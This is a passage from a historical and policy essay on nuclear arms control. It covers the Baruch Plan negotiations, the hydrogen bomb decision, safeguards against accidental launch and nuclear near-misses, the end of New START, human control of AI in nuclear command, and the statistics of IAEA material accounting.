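The consultants hoped to denature bomb material, much as manufacturers denature alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable but still useful in industry. Engineers would mix uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The mixture would still work as reactor fuel, but it would make a poor explosive or none at all. Ordinary chemistry could not separate the isotopes, just as it cannot separate those in natural uranium.

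The public soon expected too much of denaturing. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after releasing the report, the Department of State (1946) published a clarification by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, two of whom, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped to write the report. They still thought denaturing would probably be useful, but said that it could not provide adequate safety by itself. Undoing it would require an enrichment plant, though a smaller one than Oak Ridge. Building the plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plant already existed. They also admitted that some denatured materials could still make a bomb, though a much less effective one. Even a bomb with a tenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb would be equivalent to more than a thousand tonnes of TNT.

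Zaidi and Dafoe say that the kind of denaturing the plan relied on is not technically possible. Their claim is too strong for uranium, because ordinary power reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb until someone enriches it further. It is much closer to the truth for plutonium, because the added isotopes make a bomb weaker and less predictable but do not prevent one.

Denaturing could therefore only delay bomb-making, and only where nobody had a secret enrichment plant. It depended on the Authority's monopoly and could not replace it. It also supported the consultants' argument that countries could safely run their own power reactors. Without denaturing, those reactors would count as dangerous, and the Authority would need something close to the complete monopoly that the consultants had wanted to avoid.

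### What would happen if the plan broke down

The consultants recognized that the Authority might not last. A country might seize the plants on its territory, with at most a token United Nations guard to stop it. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized its share, others would have similar plants on their own soil and could respond.

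In the spring of 1946 all the large atomic energy plants were in the United States, so other countries had only American good intentions to rely on. Spreading the plants across different countries would have given them a better reason to feel safe.

The plan would also have brought many more countries close to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to make one. A country that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants among countries would have made cheating less rewarding, because other countries could soon have built bombs too. But if the plan had broken down, several countries could have raced to build a bomb, each about a year away from having one.

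### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Baruch presented his plan to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and most of the consultants' reasoning, but Zaidi and Dafoe describe his changes as more hawkish and friendlier to business.

Baruch's most controversial change was to allow no veto for a country that broke the atomic treaty. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto a penalty in the Security Council. Baruch's speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing an Authority plant. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, arguing that a bomb could strike before a debate had finished. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a foreign policy institute, notes that automatic punishment went much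 further than the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report had relied mainly on early warning, which would give other countries time to act alone or together.

Delegates praised the speech in public, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many of them privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Their criticism had merit, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, which a UN vote could neither create nor remove. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value.

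Baruch also gave the Authority less to do. It would manage or own the activities that could endanger world security and license the rest. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as handing mining and refining to private industry. Baruch was vaguer in his speech, saying that control of uranium deposits would depend on local geology and economics.

They also point out that Baruch put a survey of Soviet uranium near the start. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped the process halfway through, having given up little. Barnard and colleagues had already given the United States this advantage by making control of raw materials the Authority's first task, and they had reassured American readers that the country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition.

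Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing a treaty that began with disarmament. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, each country would also have six months to pass laws against violations. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would work on preventing misuse. The permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto.

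Critics said that the treaty banned weapons but provided no way to check compliance. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko replied in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. He added that the Security Council could impose sanctions. This again would have let the Soviet Union block any sanction against itself.

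### Who would go first

Both plans called for a world without national atomic weapons and with some kind of international control. They differed mainly over the order of the steps. Nobody ever agreed on a timetable, but Acheson's committee expected the Authority to take over raw materials first, then production plants and finally explosives. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when an adequate control system was working.

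| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | If the Soviet Union cheats, the United States has | If the United States cheats, the Soviet Union has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American plan, first: uranium | Some secret theory and control of its uranium | Secrecy about its deposits and control of them | Its bombs and its plants | No bomb, and its deposits are known |
| American plan, next: plants | Control of its production plants | The right to build its own | Its bombs, and plants it could take back | At best, an Authority plant it could seize |
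| American plan, last: bombs | Its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them | Nothing more | Authority plants, perhaps a year from a bomb | Authority plants, perhaps a year from a bomb |
| Soviet plan, first three months | All its bombs | Only the right to make bombs | Plants and skilled people, but no bombs | No bomb, and no way to find hidden ones |

Each side proposed an order of steps that put the larger early risk on the other. The Americans would have kept their bombs through every stage in which Soviet deception was most likely to matter, while the Soviets wanted those bombs destroyed before any inspector had looked for a Soviet bomb programme.

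Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United States had to share in the first step, just to discuss the plan, might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year programme. But Soviet spies had already taken much of it, so the American sacrifice was probably smaller than the committee thought.

The Soviet plan would not have required the United States to destroy many bombs, since it still had fewer than 20 in 1947. But Washington regarded those few bombs as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe while American troops were going home, according to *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy (OSTI). The plan also offered Moscow no protection against bombs that the Americans might hide. This lack of protection fits the view, held by the historians Zaidi and Dafoe follow, that the Soviet Union never expected the United States to accept.

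Smaller steps might have divided the risk more evenly. The version of the plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 would have let a later stage begin before an earlier one had finished. But some steps are hard to divide, because a country that has shown its uranium deposits to foreign geologists cannot make them secret again.

### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet position on inspection softened during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that the Soviet side appeared to oppose any inspection. On 7 November Molotov suggested proposing permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could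 make everyday decisions by majority vote. But he would not give up the veto on punishment, and he still wanted an early treaty banning the weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe's summary places the final vote in the Security Council. But Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a same-day report for the New York Herald Tribune, places it in the Atomic Energy Commission, as does the Wilson Center essay. At 3:27 p.m. on 30 December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's main principles: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Energy Department's history gives the date as 31 December, which was the deadline for sending the report to the Security Council.

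The Commission could only make recommendations. The Security Council had to act on its report, and the Soviet Union could veto any action there. Kihss called the Commission's vote a triumph for the American plan and described the veto as the only major disagreement. He was too optimistic, because Gromyko repeated on the day of the vote that he wanted a ban like the one in his June treaty, and the dispute over the order of the steps was no closer to being settled.

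In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for a second report. By then the plan was, in OSTI's words, a dead letter, although token debate went on into 1948. A draft Soviet instruction from November 1948 rejected a proposed system of quotas for atomic production unless it came with a ban on the weapons.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Bush and James Conant, another senior science adviser, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came just over four years after the first American test. The United States had more than 100 bombs by then.

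### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so removing one would probably not have saved the plan. One way to test this is to ask, for each proposed cause, whether the talks could have succeeded without it.

Baruch's changes are the least convincing explanation for the plan's failure. Even if the United States had offered the Acheson–Lilienthal Report unchanged, the Soviets would still have had to open their territory to surveyors while the Americans kept their bombs. The veto clause did give the Soviet Union a good public reason to object, and the threat of punishment made the plan look more hostile.

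Mistrust explains more. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had worsened before Baruch spoke. In February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of the year the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. But mistrust was not an independent cause, because it would have mattered less if either side had found an order of steps that did not require it to trust the other. The consultants thought the plan would be unwise without a real hope of good faith.

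Sovereignty was an obstacle on both sides. Stalin eventually accepted inspectors in principle, but that was a much smaller concession than letting an international body own mines and plants on Soviet soil. Nobody tested whether Americans would have accepted international ownership on their own soil. Baruch offered his plan subject to American "constitutional processes", so Congress could still have refused to hand over Oak Ridge and Hanford.

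Some of what each side said in 1946 was propaganda, but Stalin's wish for a bomb probably did more to decide the outcome. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the date of Stalin's order supports it.

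Stalin's determination to have a bomb and the American refusal to disarm before controls were working each look strong enough to have defeated the plan on its own. That supports Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement about the 1946 talks. It does not show that international control was impossible from the start, because nobody had made the Soviets a serious offer before Hiroshima.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case and that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American one. This gap matters most for the cause that looks strongest. The cables show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but the Wilson Center essay warns that this does not mean they thought agreement possible or desirable. If further Soviet records showed that Stalin would have slowed his programme in return for a better American offer, the case that the failure was overdetermined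 would be much weaker.

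## Preventing accidental and unauthorised nuclear use, 1949 to today

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States had to decide whether to respond by building a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The Super, as physicists then called it, would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Edward Teller had wanted to build one since the war. David Lilienthal led the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build the bomb. Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, and all eight advised against it.

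They were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general. In the same report the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for more fissile material and more work on battlefield bombs. Its objections were to the Super in particular:

- The Super had no upper limit on its size, because its makers could keep adding cheap deuterium. One bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it against military targets alone.
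- The American stock of atomic bombs could already answer a Soviet Super with comparable effect.
- Building an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own.
- It had no known or foreseeable civilian use.

The last point made this case simpler than the one planners had faced in 1946, because a ban on the Super would have sacrificed only military strength, without the loss of medicine and power that a ban on all atomic work would have brought.

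The advisers disagreed about how to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted an unconditional American commitment. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to make the same pledge, which they thought could work even without inspectors. Calculation alone could not show whether a design would ignite, so any country that wanted the weapon would have to test it, and others would probably detect the test. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust in the air.

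The Atomic Energy Commission normally decided such matters itself after consulting the military, but its members were divided over the hydrogen bomb. In a report printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they said they could not finally resolve the problem. Teller, several senators and the military chiefs pressed for the bomb. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence for about seven minutes. By Lilienthal's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it and, when told they could, said the United States had no choice. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned the same way about Germany in 1940. The U.S. government never asked the Soviet government whether it would accept a pledge not to build the bomb.

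The advisers had doubted that the Soviet Union was certain to build a hydrogen bomb within ten years. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. This counts heavily against the idea that a good example would have stopped Stalin. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, defended the advice in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and relied on its fission bombs while it caught up. York's argument is stronger than the argument from example because it does not depend on Stalin's good will.

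Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. Milestone Documents attributes his change of mind mainly to his belief that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was inevitable. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer gave a less political reason: the new design was "technically sweet".

### Locks, keys and orders

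A state that keeps nuclear weapons wants them always to work when the rightful authority gives the order and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. To meet the "never" requirement, American engineers and officials have built several layers of control, each of which prevents something different.

The oldest safeguard is the US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Today an aide follows the president with the war plans, and the president carries a card of codes to prove their identity. Neither Congress nor the secretary of defence has to approve the order. This prevents a general from starting a nuclear war on his own judgement, but it doesn't stop a president from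 making a terrible decision.

A permissive action link is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon that guards against use by thieves, allied governments and disobedient crews. The weapon cannot be armed without the right code, and later versions of the switch disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. Members of Congress who visited NATO bases in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, with a lone American sentry guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these switches for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

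The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second centre normally also has to send its own launch command. The rule stops a single deranged or bribed officer, but not a crew acting together.

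Preventing accidental detonation is an engineering problem. A nuclear weapon uses ordinary explosive to squeeze its fissile core, and that explosive can go off in a fire or crash. Engineers therefore design the weapon so that a detonation starting at any single point squeezes the core unevenly and produces almost no nuclear yield. They also put two safety devices in the firing circuit: a "strong link", which closes only when it receives a distinctive signal that stray current is very unlikely to produce, and a "weak link", which fails early in a fire and disables the weapon.

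In 1968 the American military required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any one accident. If 30,000 weapons each carried a one-in-a-billion chance, the combined chance would be about 0.003%. Nobody can confirm such figures by testing, because that would take millions of trials. Engineers instead multiply the failure rates of separate parts, so the true risk could be higher if failures are linked.

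Commanders have resisted locks on nuclear weapons because each one adds a way for a legitimate launch to fail. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force set one set of launch codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. President Eisenhower is known to have authorised some commanders in the 1950s to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington.

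The greatest pressure on a decision to launch is lack of time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and missiles in fixed silos may not survive an attack. A president who wants to be sure of launching them before they are destroyed might have only a few minutes to decide, based on data from a warning system.

### What failed and what held

On the night of 23 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on routine airborne alert leaked fuel and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, dropping two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each. The breakup pulled out rods that a crew would normally withdraw when dropping a bomb. One bomb opened its parachute and ran through most of its arming sequence. It did not explode because one switch, which the crew had to set from the aircraft, was still on "safe". Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons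 laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969 and thought a short circuit during the breakup could credibly have moved that switch. Investigators found the other bomb's switch in the "arm" position, but the rest of its sequence had not run.

Failed communication caused the danger aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962. American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the crew, who had been out of contact for some time, apparently never heard. The batteries were low and the heat on board was extreme. Vadim Orlov, the officer whose account Hellman and Cerf retell, credited Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who was aboard, with helping to calm the captain. Arkhipov's own account puts the alarm later, after the submarine had surfaced under the lights and guns of American aircraft. The accounts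 agree that no coded lock prevented the captain from firing the submarine's nuclear torpedo.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Someone had run a training scenario on a computer connected to the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms.

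The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov kept a false warning from moving up the chain of command, but he had no power to launch anything, so the common claim that he alone prevented a war goes too far.

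Petrov's suspicion was sound because a false alarm was far more likely than a real attack. Suppose a real surprise attack would come once in 1,000 years and a warning system gives a convincing false alarm once in ten years. About 99 out of 100 convincing alarms would then be false. A better sensor reduces false alarms, but as long as real attacks are extremely rare, an alarm by itself is poor evidence of one.

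### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have parts that interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where small faults combined in a way that confused the operators.

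Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The opposing school, high reliability theory, drew on organisations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers to argue that leaders who put safety first, add backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes can run dangerous systems almost without accident. Nuclear weapons should have been an easy case for that school, since few organisations had more money or stronger reasons to be careful. But Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents in the archives, many unknown even to senior officials. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing a fence. A wrongly wired alarm at a Wisconsin airfield then sent pilots to nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

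Sagan thought backup systems could themselves add to the danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling above its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar station suddenly went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked it. In January 1968 the bomber on duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosive in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice. If the plane had hit the radar station, or if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the United States might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

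Defenders of the safeguards can reply that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion. The Goldsboro switch worked, as did the cross-check against other sensors in 1979. The Thule bombs spread contamination but produced no nuclear yield. Organisations also learned from the incidents. The United States ended airborne nuclear alerts soon after Thule in 1968 and adopted the safety standards the same year.

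This reply is right about 1979 and partly right about Goldsboro. It is much weaker for B-59, where the staff commander could easily have been on another submarine, and for Petrov, who trusted his own judgement over equipment that indicated incoming missiles. Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents should happen, so one quiet decade hardly counts against it. Sagan's evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that careful organisations still produce dangerous failures and that designed safeguards have not caught all of them.

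### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Many people argue that deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, has proved safe because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The repeated-risk formula makes it possible to test this argument by giving the chance of 81 years without such use for any constant yearly risk.

| Yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it |
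|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 78% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record makes a risk of 10% a year very hard to believe, and statisticians would conventionally reject rates above about 3.6%. It does little to distinguish between lower rates. Someone who initially thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by about two to one. That is real evidence for deterrence, but they should still see a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 1%.

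The historical record can also mislead because only survivors can examine it. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone alive to look back would find no nuclear wars, however high the risk had been. But a single bomb on one city would leave billions of people to record it, and so would most nuclear wars, so their absence is some evidence about how likely they were. It is much weaker evidence about the small share of wars that might end civilisation.

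A low rate in the 1990s, when Russia and the United States were dismantling weapons, would not guarantee a low rate in a decade when both have stopped limiting them.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

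President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Donald Trump did not accept, and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense, because it ignored China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) also quotes Lynn Rusten, a former arms control official, who acknowledged the treaty's shortcomings but thought its end removed a foundation for stability. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and from 2023 Russia also withheld the data the treaty required.

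Experts estimate that the United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each, of which about 1,700 are deployed on long-range systems. The deployed figure is above the New START limit of 1,550 mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and one projection puts it at about 1,000 by 2030. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal too. The world total is still far below its mid-1980s level of about 70,000.

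Nothing has replaced the treaty. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds for saying a formal dialogue would begin. A Kremlin aide, Yuri Ushakov, later said no separate three-way consultations were planned, according to Башинформ's *Ушаков* (2026).

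Some less prominent arrangements survive, and they address false alarms more directly than the caps did. The United States and Russia still notify each other before launching certain missiles, and each runs a risk reduction centre around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to reassure Russia that the American alert was not aimed at it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) proposes extending both measures to China, which has a launch notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States. China gave voluntary notice of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026, so extending these measures is one of the more realistic next steps.

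### Keeping people in charge of launch decisions

AI is now used in systems that inform launch decisions. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI "integral" to his command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

The risk of using AI in nuclear systems depends heavily on the task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who listed eight possible uses, from weapons research and maintenance to early warning and directing forces. They saw less danger in research and potentially extreme danger in advice to decision-makers. One panellist argued that slow decisions can be useful, because the time leaders take to consult and to talk to the other side can calm a crisis. *Artificial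 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible gains in nuclear safety and security, planning and predictive maintenance, provided that people keep making the critical decisions.

The major nuclear powers have mostly endorsed that condition in public statements. The Biden administration did so in 2022, and Britain and France followed the same year, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In 2024 Biden and Xi issued a simpler statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) counted four of the five major nuclear powers as having made such political statements, but found no agreement on what they mean in practice. The fifth is Russia.

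In late 2025 a UN draft resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December. The United States, Britain and France had already endorsed the principle themselves but were unwilling to let the Assembly demand it of them, and they voted against the resolution, as did Russia. The American delegation had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

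Even a firm promise to keep a human in the loop would leave open how much that person contributes. The phrase has historically meant that people check what the warning systems report, deal with faults and make the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, calls the principle necessary but insufficient in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He worries that faster systems will shorten the time for judgement, and that leaders under stress will trust a machine's high-confidence output over their own doubts. Petrov's case supports him. Petrov could discount the satellite warning partly because the system was new and he knew its weaknesses. An officer whose system has been right for years would find that harder, and would have no better way of telling a false alarm from a real attack.

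At the Shenzhen meeting Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments have not settled which operations it covers or how much human involvement is enough. Monitoring would be harder than it was under New START, because an inspector can count the warheads on a missile but cannot easily tell how much an officer relied on software.

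## Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, 1953 to today

Codes and two-person rules helped the nuclear powers control their own weapons but did not stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. International ownership of atomic plants would have addressed that, but the proposal had failed by 1948. Under the bargain that replaced it, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they kept the right to nuclear power.

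### The bargain

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Material given to the agency could not go into bombs, and unlike the American plan of 1946, the scheme could begin without inspections in the Soviet Union.

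The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, but it never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. Governments preferred to deal with each other directly, and the United States and others supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. That left the agency to promote nuclear energy and check that the material it monitored stayed in peaceful use.

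Sharing the technology also spread the means of making bombs. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion in 1974. An American official had already written in 1955 that many countries would be able to make large amounts of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes" (quoted in Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023).

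The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, turned this loose trade into a set of promises:

- The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) would not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them.
- Every other member would never make or acquire them, and would accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work.
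- All members kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it would do so.
- All members would negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. In practice this was a duty of the five.

A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Inspections, like the promises, are unequal. The five nuclear powers let the IAEA into facilities they choose and may withdraw material from its oversight, according to the agency's conclusions for 2024, reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so inspectors there see only the plants and materials that each government has agreed to let them inspect.

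The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets nations run their own enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors as long as inspectors can monitor them. The American consultants of 1946 had unanimously rejected a similar arrangement because inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system for detecting whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. For most countries they work like this:

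1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that hold it. One exception is material for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuel for submarines, which a government can take out of safeguards for a time by arrangement with the agency.
2. Operators keep accounts as a bank does. They record what was there at the start, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they can measure at the end. Any difference is called material unaccounted for.
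3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, so that they can tell whether anyone has touched the material between visits.
4. Inspectors come to compare the books with reality. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples and use radiation detectors to make sure that a fuel assembly is not a dummy.
5. Where a government has accepted an Additional Protocol, it also reports on related work such as uranium mining, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit places where the government has declared no nuclear material, and can swab surfaces for particles that enrichment leaves behind.

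Each check is meant to detect a way of cheating. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several, including falsifying records, tampering with cameras, and borrowing material from another plant to fill a gap on inspection day. Without the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement dating from 1997, inspectors are good at checking whether a country's declaration is correct but poor at finding out whether it is complete.

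The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a weapon, and sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect that material is missing.

| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
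|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure chemical compounds | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's quantity threshold and its detection-time goals are both open to criticism. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a high threshold, since the Nagasaki bomb used about six. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, yet the goal for metal is three or four times longer. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished bomb parts weeks before the next one. The conversion times are worst-case estimates,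 however, which assume that the state has already built every workshop it needs and tested the rest of the weapon.

### Ten bombs' worth of doubt

Reactors are easy to check because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. Plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder are much harder to check, and the hardest are those that dissolve spent fuel to extract plutonium.

Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the amount Japan designed its Rokkasho plant for, and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%. The uncertainty in the yearly account is then 0.01 × 8,000 = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if the operator diverted nothing, the account would often be off by tens of kilograms in either direction.

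Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If 80 kg is one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely results scatter), the alarm must be set at about 1.65 × 80, or 132 kg, to limit false alarms to one every twenty years on average. An operator who took 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm that year from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors would be 95% sure of detecting a loss only if it reached about 3.3 × 80, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

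Checking the plant's material balance every month makes smaller losses detectable. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so the uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to about 22 kg, which is still enough for nearly three bombs. With a 5% false alarm rate each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel and come to about 23 kg over a year. If they come from one badly calibrated instrument, they are all in the same direction and add up to 80 kg.

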